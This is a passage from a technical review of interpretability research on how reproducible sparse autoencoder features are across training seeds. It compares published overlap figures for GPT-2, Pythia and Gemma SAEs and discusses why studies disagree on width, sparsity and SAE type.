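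An earlier EleutherAI blog post justifies the 0.7 threshold by noting that it excludes more than 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree. For this pair, then, almost any latent that fails the shared-feature rule's agreement test would have failed the threshold anyway, so the count depends mainly on whether both cosines reach 0.7.

### Why the blog post has 53%

The blog post reports that two runs share 53% of their features, 11 percentage points more than the paper. One would expect some difference in design, but the descriptions match closely:

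| | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model and site | Pythia-160M, layer 6 MLP | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP |
| SAE | TopK, 32K latents | TopK, 32,768 latents |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens of the Pile | First 8 billion tokens of the Pile |
| Order of the text | Same in both runs | Same in both runs |
| Matching | Hungarian algorithm, encoder and decoder | Hungarian algorithm, encoder and decoder |
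| Threshold | Both cosines above 0.7 | Both cosines at least 0.7 |
| Mean cosine where the matchings agree | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mean cosine where they disagree | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shared features | 53% | 42% |

The wording of the threshold differs slightly, but that doesn't explain the difference in results, because hardly any cosine similarity will equal 0.7 exactly. Random sampling of latents doesn't explain it either, because with more than 32,000 latents, the standard error of a percentage is about 0.3 points if the latents are treated as independent draws.

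There are two possible explanations, and neither text confirms either. The SAEs may have differed in a setting that the blog post omits, such as k, since Paulo and Belrose find that overlap falls as k rises. Or the SAEs may have been the same but counted differently, which the identical mean cosines make plausible. The blog post's plots measure a latent's similarity by averaging its encoder and decoder cosines. Counting by that average would be more lenient than testing each cosine separately, because a pair with cosines of 0.78 and 0.66 would pass the averaged test but fail the stated rule. This is a guess, though, because the blog post states the stricter rule.

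The 42% figure is the better one to use because it appears in both the preprint and the conference version. The unexplained gap is still a useful warning that a ten-point difference between two studies of this kind may come from details that neither reports.

### What nine runs add

With only two runs, a latent that fails to match may be rare or may be missing from the other run by chance. More runs help to separate these cases. The blog post adds a third SAE, which lowers the share of the first SAE's latents without any counterpart from 47% to 35%. So only about a quarter of the latents missing from the second run appear in the third, whereas about half of all latents appear in any one run. Latents that fail to match once are evidently more likely to fail again.

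Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine with the same data order and different starting weights. They matched all 36 pairs. Then, for every group of m runs chosen from the nine, they took each run in turn as the base and calculated the share of its latents with no counterpart in any of the other m − 1 runs. They averaged these shares over all groups and bases for each m from 2 to 9. For m = 5, the average covers 630 combinations of group and base.

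With nine runs, about 35% of latents still have no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of matching in each of those runs, independently of its matches in the rest, only about 1% (0.58 to the eighth power) would be unmatched. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur. If 42% is typical of all the pairs of runs, a latent has an average of 3.4 matches in the eight other runs, and the 65% of latents with at least one match have an average of about five.

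The number of unmatched latents grows as runs are added. Each of the nine dictionaries has around 11,500 latents that none of the others contains, for a total of more than 100,000, over three times the width of a single SAE. Dead latents probably account for little of this, because Paulo and Belrose counted firings over 10 million tokens and found that only a few latents fired rarely.

They then fitted a curve to the unmatched share u as a function of the number of runs:

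u(m) = a · m^(−b) + c

Without the offset c, the curve is an ordinary power law, and the unmatched share keeps falling towards zero as m grows. A power law that passes through 58% at two runs and 35% at nine would reach about 16% at a hundred. Paulo and Belrose found that the curve fits significantly better with an offset, so the unmatched share seems to level off above zero. They conclude that some latents will never have a counterpart when one trains a small number of SAEs.

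However, nine runs cannot show that a latent would never recur. A latent with a 1% chance of appearing in each new run has a 92% chance of being absent from all eight other runs, so it would usually look unique to one run. The offset also comes from a fit to only eight points, which share most of their data because the groups overlap. The fit describes how slowly the unmatched share falls up to nine runs, but the limit it implies is an extrapolation.

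### Width, training length, layer and site

Paulo and Belrose also varied the settings of their SAEs. They plot most of these results, and state the direction of each trend but few values.

On Pythia-160M, SAEs with more latents share a smaller fraction of their features across runs, with everything else fixed. The SAEs released by EleutherAI range from 768 latents, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation, to 131K. At the largest width, according to the blog post, matching by encoder and matching by decoder give different partners for over 30% of latents, so those latents count as unmatched before any threshold applies. The project stopped at 131K latents because one run of the matching algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

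The main Pythia and Llama figures do not show how large this width effect is. The SAEs with 30% overlap are four times as wide as those with 42%, but the language model, the training text and the number of dimensions also differ. Paulo and Belrose write that smaller models tend to have higher overlap, based on a comparison of several models at what they report as a fixed ratio of latents to dimensions. Under a fixed ratio, a model whose activations have more dimensions gets a wider SAE, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of model size and SAE width. The evidence for their remark that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale" is strongest for width on one model.

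Longer training, by contrast, increases the overlap between two Pythia SAEs, so part of the disagreement between briefly trained SAEs comes from stopping early. The 42% was measured after 8 billion tokens, a long run compared with those in the GPT-2 studies, and the SAEs still differed.

In the paper, these trends led Paulo and Belrose to question whether feature absorption explains the disagreement between runs. Absorption occurs when a latent for something general, such as words starting with L, doesn't fire on a particular word because a more specific latent, such as one for "lion", fires instead. Two runs might absorb different words and so learn different latents. In the blog post, EleutherAI treats frequently firing latents without a counterpart as evidence of absorption or the related splitting of features. But according to earlier work cited in the paper, absorption increases with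 longer training and with fewer active latents. If it were the main cause of disagreement, overlap should fall with longer training and rise with k, and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse in both cases. Only the effect of width fits, since wider SAEs have more absorption and less overlap.

They also found no direct evidence of absorption in their MLP SAEs, but they caution that the available test was developed mostly for SAEs on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The trends are therefore stronger evidence against absorption as the main cause, though they don't rule it out for particular latents.

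An SAE's position in the model has a smaller and less regular effect on overlap. In Pythia-160M, overlap is almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs on MLP outputs overlap more than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

### Why the early figures are so much higher

The stated percentages come from comparisons that differ in nearly every respect:

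| Study | Model and site | SAE type and width | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 6 | ReLU, 46,080 (about 26,000 live) | Nearest neighbour by decoder, no threshold | "Similar", no percentage |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 8 | ReLU, between 768 and 98,304 | Nearest neighbour by decoder, cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
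| EleutherAI | Pythia-160M, MLP, layer 6 | TopK, 32K | Shared-feature rule | 53% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | TopK, 32,768 | Shared-feature rule | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one MLP | TopK, 131K | Shared-feature rule | 30% |

Paulo and Belrose suggest that the early figures were higher because the SAEs had fewer latents and used ReLU instead of TopK. The first reason doesn't explain the result from Braun and colleagues, whose dictionary was wider than the one that gave the 42% figure, unless only live latents are counted. It may or may not explain the result from Leask and colleagues, who trained both much narrower and much wider SAEs. The second reason has direct support, because Paulo and Belrose trained several types of SAE on GPT-2 and found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK.

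Training length and site don't help to explain why the early studies' figures are higher, because both should have made them lower. The early SAEs were trained on 300 to 410 million tokens instead of 8 billion, and on GPT-2's residual stream, where Paulo and Belrose found less overlap than in its MLPs. These trends may not carry over exactly to the early studies, because the training-length sweep used TopK SAEs on Pythia.

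The counting rule must account for some of the gap. Since one-to-one matching barely changes Paulo and Belrose's count, the encoder requirement is the more likely cause. Leask and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, so their 94% includes any latents whose decoders match but whose encoders don't. On Pythia, encoder and decoder cosines are strongly correlated, which limits the number of such latents, but many pairs could still have one cosine just above 0.7 and the other just below. Without a decoder-only count for the Pythia pair, we cannot tell how much of the gap between 94% and 42% comes from the type of SAE and how much from the counting rule.

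## Ensembles of many runs: how often each feature comes back

Comparing two runs shows only whether each latent in one reappears in the other. Paulo and Belrose's nine runs suggested that some latents recur much more often than others, but eight comparisons are too few to estimate how often. In June 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues at the technology company T-Tech published a study with 96 runs, enough for a reasonably precise estimate of each latent's probability of reappearing.

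### 96 runs on one layer of GPT-2

All 96 are TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each run used a billion token activations from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Each training step used a batch of 8,192 activations sampled at random from a buffer of about 262,000. Every run used the same batches in the same order, so the runs differ only in their starting weights.

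The reappearance probability of each latent in the anchor run is the share of the 95 other runs that contain a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent with a match in 76 of them scores 0.80, with a standard error of about four percentage points. With only two other runs, the estimate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The result might depend on the choice of anchor, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the count with five different anchors and plotted the variation.

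### Two peaks, and a good deal in between

The average reappearance probability is about 0.75, but the distribution has a large peak near 1 and a smaller, separate peak near 0. Of all latents, 52.2% are stable, with matches in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and 9.8% are unstable, with matches in at most 4. If every latent had the same 0.75 chance of reappearing, nearly all would have matches in 60 to 85 runs, and almost none would meet either threshold.

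The lower peak is narrow. Among latents whose automatically generated description scored well, 1,020 recur in fewer than 5% of the other runs, but only 220 recur in 5% to 10% of them. At the upper end, 6,547 recur in at least 95% and 1,053 in 90% to 95%. (These counts leave out latents with poor descriptions, so they show the shape of the two peaks better than their true sizes.)

The latents that are neither stable nor unstable make up 38% of the dictionary, or about 6,200. Gerasimov and colleagues write that relatively few latents lie in the middle, but that holds only for narrow bands within this wide range. Given the overall average of 0.75, these intermediate latents must recur in about 60% of runs on average. A researcher who picks a latent from a single run has a good chance of picking one of them, and a second run might not contain it.

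Some latents have no match in any of the 95 other runs. A latent with more than about a 3% chance of a match in any given run would have less than a 5% chance of going unmatched in all 95. This upper limit on their chance of recurring is much lower than the one from the nine-run study.

### One ensemble, several headlines

The same 96 runs could support any of these figures:

| What is counted | Share of the anchor's latents |
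|---|---|
| Match in one other run, on average | about 75% |
| Match in both of two other runs | 64% to 73% |
| Match in at least 91 of 95 other runs (stable) | 52% |
| Match in at least 5 of 95 other runs | 90% |
| Match in at most 4 of 95 other runs (unstable) | 10% |

The second row is a calculation from the published figures, which fix the range but not the exact value.

The 75% is the average overlap between the anchor and one other run, so it is the figure to compare with the two-run studies. It lies between the 94% of Leask and colleagues and the 42% of Paulo and Belrose. The matching rule is the same as in Leask and colleagues, who also used GPT-2, but the SAEs are TopK, like those of Paulo and Belrose. The difference from the 42% is real in at least one respect, the share of latents with no match in any of eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose found a share of about 35%, while the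 published figures for the GPT-2 ensemble imply less than 20%. The two studies differ in language model, position in the model, width and whether encoders must agree, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

The second row of the table makes a comparison with Lim and colleagues possible, since they call a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other runs. Their TopK SAEs all have k = 64 and 16 latents per dimension here:

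| Model | Layer | Width | Training tokens | Match in both other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3 of 6 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 6 of 12 | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 12 of 24 | 16,384 | 500 million | 56.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 of 12 | 12,288 | 500 million | 57.2% |

At first sight the GPT-2 figure of 57.2% is a little better than the 52.2% from the 96-run ensemble. By the same definition, however, the ensemble would score at least 64%, so its SAEs agree more. The likeliest reason is training length, because the GPT-2 SAEs of Lim and colleagues had half as many tokens, and the two models with the shorter training are also the two lowest in the table. Layer, width and training text differ too. (The second half of the Pythia-160m training repeated the first half's text, after an interruption, so its billion tokens are not all distinct.)

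### Results by model, layer and width

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, a larger open model from Google, at three widths. The table gives the unstable and stable shares in percent, in that order:

| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 / 33.9 | 16.1 / 35.6 | 8.8 / 38.7 |
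| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0 / 44.7 | 6.6 / 44.0 | 5.1 / 43.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1 / 48.4 | 3.5 / 47.0 | 4.0 / 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6 / 42.1 | 10.9 / 55.8 | 4.9 / 63.4 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2 / 51.3 | 9.6 / 56.9 | 46.8 / 31.6 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4 / 46.1 | 7.7 / 52.7 | 11.4 / 45.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2 / 65.3 | 2.7 / 64.7 | 2.1 / 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3 / 56.3 | 1.2 / 54.8 | 2.4 / 48.2 |
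| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5 / 68.1 | 0.8 / 62.9 | 2.0 / 50.9 |

The stable group makes up 32% to 68% of the dictionary across settings. The unstable group varies more, from 0.5% to 47%, so the share of features that "never" recur depends heavily on the SAE's location in the model and its width.

In GPT-2, later layers have fewer unstable latents and more stable ones. A separate series of 21 runs per layer, all at k = 64 and a width of 16,384, shows the same trend across the whole model. In that series, stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close counterpart in an SAE trained on the next layer. Gemma's unstable share also mostly falls with depth, but its stable share dips at layer 12. In Pythia-160M, the stable share is highest at layer 7 for the two smaller widths. This is closer to what Paulo and Belrose found in the same model's MLPs, where overlap was lower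 at both ends of the model.

Gemma's SAEs agree well for such a large model. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller models tend to have higher overlap at a fixed ratio of latents to dimensions. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions and GPT-2's have 768, so a fair comparison is between Gemma at a width of 65,536 (28 latents per dimension) and GPT-2 at 16,384 (21 per dimension). At these widths, Gemma's stable shares are 48% to 59% and GPT-2's are 34% to 48%, the opposite of the earlier trend. Three language models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, particularly as they also differ in training data and design.

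### When more width helps

These results conflict with earlier work most clearly on the effect of width. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features, all else being equal, but in the table above, the effect of width depends on the layer.

At layer 4 of GPT-2, widening the SAE from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cuts the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% and raises the stable share by about five points. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the same change cuts the unstable share by almost two thirds and raises the stable share from 42.1% to 63.4%. Both results suggest that wider SAEs don't always agree less.

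Most of the other rows conflict less with that rule. The stable share is lower at the largest width than at the smallest in seven of the nine rows, though by only half a point at layer 10 of Pythia. In two of the seven, layer 7 of GPT-2 and layer 7 of Gemma, the unstable share also falls, so the average overlap could have moved either way.

The evidence for the earlier rule also came from a different part of the model. Paulo and Belrose varied the width of SAEs on Pythia's MLP outputs, while Gerasimov and colleagues worked on the residual stream, and the two studies count matches differently. Although neither study tested this, the layer-4 results may mean that a narrow SAE has room for only some of the features available at an early layer, so different runs learn different subsets. A wider SAE would then have to leave out fewer features.

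In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, by contrast, the unstable share rises with width, from 6.2% to 9.6% with the first doubling and then to 46.8% with the second. Gerasimov and colleagues note that some Pythia settings depart from the general pattern, but they do not explain this jump. Dead latents may be responsible. They seldom match across random starts, so a large number of them would produce both a huge unstable group and an unusually small middle group (21.6% of the dictionary, the smallest in the table). Training can fail in this way, as it did for Lim and colleagues at k = 256. But the results by width don't include counts of dead latents, so this explanation is a guess, and it would be unwise to treat the 46.8% as a general effect of width.

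The number of stable latents rises with width even where the stable share falls. At layer 18 of Gemma, quadrupling the width lowers the share from 68.1% to 50.9% but raises the number of stable latents in one dictionary from about 11,200 to 33,400. In every row, the wider SAE has at least 2.4 times as many stable latents. Near-duplicates within a dictionary could inflate these counts, since each would match the same partner, but Lim and colleagues found almost none in their own SAEs. A wide SAE may therefore be better for someone who wants a large collection of reproducible features.

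### Two results for the same GPT-2 setting

Gerasimov and colleagues report two different pairs of figures for what looks like the same GPT-2 setting, TopK SAEs at layer 7 with 16,384 latents. The main experiment and the comparison of SAE types both give 52.2% stable and 9.8% unstable, while the results by width give 44.7% and 8.0%. Gerasimov and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they do not state the sparsity level, the number of runs or the amount of training text specifically for the second pair.

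Both the stable and unstable shares are lower in the second pair, and most of the obvious explanations don't fit this. A higher k, less training and a stricter cosine threshold each lower the stable share but raise the unstable one. Reversing any of these changes has the opposite effects, so none of them alone can lower both shares.

Using fewer runs could well lower both the stable and unstable shares. With 20 runs there are 19 comparisons, and a single miss puts a latent at 18/19, or 0.947, just below the 0.95 cut-off. A latent must therefore match in every other run to count as stable, and in none to count as unstable. A latent with a 97% chance of reappearing in any new run has an 84% chance of counting as stable with 95 comparisons, but only a 56% chance with 19. A latent with a 3% chance of reappearing has the same chances of counting as unstable. Some latents with intermediate chances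 of reappearing would enter each group by luck, so the net effect depends on the whole distribution.

This explanation works only if the results by width came from 20 or fewer runs. The layer-by-layer series used 21, which allows one miss in 20 comparisons. If the results by width came from those same runs, something else must be the cause. For now, 52.2% is the better documented figure for this setting. The results by width are more useful for comparing one cell with another, if all the cells used the same number of runs.

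### Ten billion tokens do not remove the unstable group

Some latents might fail to recur because training stopped too early. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the main experiment with training lengths from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and trained the same number of runs at each length.

The unstable share falls quickly at first and then levels off at about 8%. It was already 9.8% after a billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in training reduced it by less than two percentage points. It is hard to tell from such a small change whether the share is still falling, but at this rate no practical amount of further training would eliminate the unstable group. The stable share rises throughout training, by smaller and smaller amounts. Since the unstable share hardly changes late in training, most of the late gain must come from intermediate latents becoming stable.

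Lim and colleagues tracked the earlier part of this process on Pythia-70m, at six points between 50 million and a billion tokens. The stable share rose along an S-shaped curve at both k = 64 and k = 128. At k = 64, it went from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion, excluding latents that matched in only one of the two other runs or fired too rarely to assess. An overlap measured on a briefly trained SAE can therefore be far below what the same recipe would reach with more training, which matters when comparing papers whose training lengths differ by a factor of ten or more.

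At k = 256, the stable share stayed near zero throughout training. Dead latents explain part of this, but only about 16% of the live latents were stable after a billion tokens. Lim and colleagues also replaced the 0.7 threshold with one fitted to each dictionary, in case a fixed value undercounted matches in SAEs with many firing latents. The share of matched latents at k = 256 rose from 1–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the 65.7–83.5% at the two lower settings. Pythia-70m's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an SAE with k = 256 uses half as many latents per token as there are dimensions, and the sparsity constraint restricts it only weakly.

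All the runs in both studies shared their data order, so on reshuffled text the unstable share might level off higher than 8%.

### A GPT-2 that has learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a GPT-2 with random weights. If agreement between runs were just as high on this untrained network, that agreement would be poor evidence about a language model. They call the test a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging demonstration in which a careless statistical analysis made a dead salmon appear to have brain activity.

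When SAEs are trained on the network with random weights, the share of stable latents falls sharply and most latents are unstable. The SAE training recipe, the GPT-2 architecture and the text were not enough to produce reproducible features without GPT-2's learned weights.

Automatic descriptions are much less useful for distinguishing the networks. Usually, one language model writes a short description of a latent from text that activates it, and a model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. Many latents from the random GPT-2 still score highly on this test.

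Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had found the same weakness on a larger scale. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with weights randomised in several ways. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and scored each latent's description by whether a language model could use it to pick out the tokens on which the latent fires. The random versions scored noticeably lower for the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. For comparison, they replaced a trained model's word vectors with random noise, drawn afresh each time a word occurred, and the scores dropped close to chance.

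This seems to be because simple patterns are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the randomised models tend to fire on one token or a handful of them, whereas latents from a trained model respond to a wider range of tokens at later layers. A random network still turns each word into its own vector, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words. A description such as "the word 'batch'" may be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about batches.

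Descriptions and stability thus test different things. A description can be accurate for a latent that exists in only one dictionary, because the scoring doesn't involve a second run. In the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability between seeds as a "faithfulness filter and null check". The random GPT-2 result supports using stability as a null check, at least for this model, since the score is low when the network has learned nothing. A faithfulness filter also has to separate the latents that reflect a trained model's workings from those that don't. Comparing whole dictionaries from two networks cannot show that a latent is stable because it reflects those workings, or that an unstable one should be discarded.

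## Which SAE types agree most: studies that contradict each other

Most of the ensembles described so far consist of TopK SAEs, and researchers disagree about whether other types would be more consistent between seeds. Two studies on GPT-2 found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more consistent than TopK SAEs. A third, on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, found that TopK SAEs were the most consistent of seven types and ReLU SAEs the least. The gaps are large whichever type came out ahead, so chance variation among a few seeds is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

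### On GPT-2, ReLU is ahead

Paulo and Belrose compared standard, Gated and TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The standard and Gated SAEs, which both use an L1 penalty, shared more features between seeds than the TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity level. The paper plots these overlaps without stating percentages.

Jumps in TopK's output can't fully explain its seed dependence, though Paulo and Belrose suspect they contribute. A Gated SAE's output also jumps when a latent's gate opens, yet Gated SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

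Gerasimov and colleagues give figures for five SAE types, all with 16,384 latents and trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single SAE to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Firing latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
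| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With just over 60 latents firing per token, 81% of the ReLU SAE's latents are stable, compared with 52% of the TopK SAE's. But the ReLU SAE reconstructs the activations less accurately, with an explained variance of 0.833 compared with 0.892 for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

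However, worse reconstruction does not explain why ReLU is more stable. The ReLU SAE with 91 latents firing per token and the TopK SAE with 32 have nearly the same explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), but 76% of the ReLU SAE's latents are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. The ReLU SAE uses almost three times as many latents per token, which makes it harder to explain an activation with a short list of features.

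JumpReLU's advantage over TopK depends on the sparsity level. At an explained variance of 0.902, 60% of JumpReLU latents are stable, compared with 50% for TopK. In the sparsest pair, with about 30 firing latents, the two types are equally stable and TopK reconstructs better. The stability gap varies because the stable share falls by about 3 percentage points for TopK, but only about 0.4 for JumpReLU, with each 0.01 gain in explained variance. For ReLU, it falls by about 2 points.

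TopK and BatchTopK are almost equally stable, so Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the hard limit itself is the main source of seed dependence, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch. But HierarchicalTopK also has a hard limit, and 72% of its latents are stable, compared with about 58% for an ordinary TopK SAE with the same explained variance, judging by the rows for k = 32 and k = 48. A hard limit may contribute to instability, but the training objective can offset much of its effect.

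### On Pythia and Gemma, TopK is ahead

Song and colleagues compared seven SAE types on the residual stream, at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile, with 16,384 latents for Pythia and 65,536 for Gemma. For each type, they tried six sparsity settings, with three seeds per setting on Pythia and two on Gemma, and reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC.

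P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually lowers its exponent, so that the penalty comes closer to counting the latents that fire. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, which encourages the smallest one to learn the most general features.

| SAE type | Pythia-160M: PW-MCC | Chosen setting | Gemma 2 2B: PW-MCC | Chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | k = 20 | 0.79 | k = 80 |
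| BatchTopK | 0.77 | k = 20 | 0.74 | k = 80 |
| Gated | 0.74 | penalty 0.06 | 0.70 | penalty 0.04 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | k = 20 | 0.58 | k = 80 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | starting penalty 0.025 | 0.57 | starting penalty 0.025 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | target L0 = 40 | 0.74 | target L0 = 40 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 0.47 | penalty 0.06 | 0.57 | penalty 0.03 |

TopK SAEs score higher on agreement than standard SAEs, by 0.34 on Pythia and 0.22 on Gemma. Song and colleagues relate this difference to a uniqueness theorem for descriptions with a fixed sparsity level, but they do not claim that TopK is best for every purpose.

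JumpReLU ranks second last on Pythia but level with BatchTopK on Gemma. Its score rises by 0.25, more than the whole range of scores on Gemma. Song and colleagues note this exception without explaining it. The two experiments differ in language model, layer and width, so a type's score in one is weak evidence of how it will score elsewhere.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from a citation error. In *Position* (2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues wrote that overlap is sometimes as low as 30% "for Standard SAEs", citing Paulo and Belrose, but the SAEs with that figure were TopK. The mistake is understandable, because Paulo and Belrose did not name the SAE type in the sentence about Llama in their January 2025 version. Their conference version calls them "Llama 8B TopK SAEs". The 30% is one of the lowest figures for TopK, but the wrong label makes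 it look like evidence that standard SAEs are inconsistent. Song and colleagues removed the words "for Standard SAEs" from their 2026 version.

The correction does not resolve the conflict, because the measurements by Song and colleagues still contradict those on GPT-2.

### Average similarity against a share above a threshold

Song and colleagues report an average, PW-MCC, while the GPT-2 studies count the features that match at a threshold of 0.7. The two measures can rank the same SAEs differently.

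The published figures limit how much this can explain. The standard SAE's average on Pythia is 0.474, so at most 68% of its pairs can reach 0.7, even if every other pair has a cosine of zero (0.474 / 0.7 = 0.68). For TopK, the average of 0.82 and the counts of pairs by cosine put the share between 54% and 83%. These ranges overlap, so a count at 0.7 could in theory reverse the ranking, but this would require most of the standard SAE's good matches to lie just above 0.7 and many of TopK's to lie just below it.

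The ReLU SAEs in the two studies also differ in how consistent they are across runs, and the different scores can't explain this. In the sparser ReLU SAE trained by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents have a match in at least 95% of the other runs, so two runs overlap by at least 77% on average (0.81 × 0.95). The standard ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues reach at most 68%. Switching from nearest-neighbour to one-to-one matching usually changes the overlap too little to close this gap.

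### Training length

Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, half as many as Gerasimov and colleagues. Agreement was still rising for some types when training ended, most clearly for BatchTopK. BatchTopK was behind the Gated SAE early in training but later overtook it, so the order of types with similar scores depends on when training stops.

Short training is a poor explanation for the standard SAE's low score, though. Leask and colleagues found their 94% overlap in ReLU SAEs trained on only 300 million tokens. The batch sizes and learning rates may differ, but 500 million tokens are evidently enough for ReLU SAEs to agree well in some settings. More training would also have helped TopK, so the ranking would reverse only if the standard SAE gained much more.

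### Sparsity, and settings at the edge of the sweep

In TopK SAEs, overlap usually falls as k rises. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia's MLP outputs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it on GPT-2, where raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% and more than doubled the unstable share. The collapse that Lim and colleagues saw at k = 256 fits this trend. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a lower k reduces the seed's influence. When many latents may fire, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations almost equally well, so the reconstruction loss does little to favor any one of them.

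Setting k too low can reduce agreement. On Gemma, Song and colleagues tried k = 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, and TopK SAEs agreed most at 80. They argue that an SAE with too few firing latents cannot represent all the active concepts, so different runs represent them inconsistently. *Beyond SAEs* reports a similar pattern for TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2. At one dictionary width, the average similarity of matched latents was 0.67 at k = 32, 0.75 at k = 64 and 0.74 at k = 128. At another width, the three values were 0.88, 0.89 and 0.84.

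Sparsity therefore affects any comparison between types, and Song and colleagues did not hold it equal. On Pythia, their chosen TopK SAE has 20 firing latents per token, while their JumpReLU SAE has a target of 40. For the standard and Gated types, the setting is a penalty, which does not by itself fix how many latents fire. They did not hold reconstruction equal either. They write that they saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency across the types, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues found one on GPT-2.

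Unequal sparsity still can't explain why the ranking reverses. On GPT-2, even the least stable ReLU SAE (76%) is more stable than the most stable TopK SAE (62%), and extending the TopK trend from k = 32 to k = 20 would add only a few percentage points. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues used each type's best setting, so the standard SAE did not rank lower merely because its setting suited TopK.

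This last point depends on the best setting being within the range they tried. On Pythia, five of the seven types did best at the sparsest end of the range:

| SAE type | Range tried | Best on Pythia | Best on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka | k from 20 to 640 | 20 (edge) | 80 |
| JumpReLU | target L0 from 20 to 640 | 40 | 40 |
| Standard | penalty from 0.012 to 0.06 | 0.06 (edge) | 0.03 |
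| P-Anneal | starting penalty from 0.006 to 0.025 | 0.025 (edge) | 0.025 (edge) |
| Gated | penalty from 0.012 to 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

All five SAE types might have scored higher on Pythia with fewer firing latents than the sweep tested, and there is no way to tell which would have gained most. The true gap between TopK and the standard SAE on Pythia could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured 0.34. But the limits of the sweep did not create TopK's lead, because TopK also led by 0.22 on Gemma, where both types did best well inside the tested range.

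### Dead latents

PW-MCC includes dead latents, which rarely match between runs, so an SAE type with many dead latents will score low even if its live latents agree very well.

As an illustration, suppose that live latents in the standard SAE match at 0.9 and dead ones at 0.1, close to what random directions would give. If f is the dead share, then

0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f = 0.47

which gives f = 0.54. If about 54% of latents were dead, they would account for the whole score, and the live latents would agree at least as well as those of TopK. The two cosines are assumptions, and the result depends on them. With live latents at 0.83, the dead share would be 49%.

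Song and colleagues' descriptions fit this explanation, though they do not give dead-latent counts by type. On Pythia, TopK and Gated SAEs had fewer dead latents and higher PW-MCC than standard and JumpReLU SAEs. The standard SAE's cosines peak at zero, which Song and colleagues take as a sign of dead latents. For TopK, their table of firing rates covers 16,263 of 16,384 matched pairs, so at most 0.7% of pairs seem to involve a latent that fires too rarely to be listed. The listed pairs have an average cosine of 0.83, barely above the overall score of 0.82.

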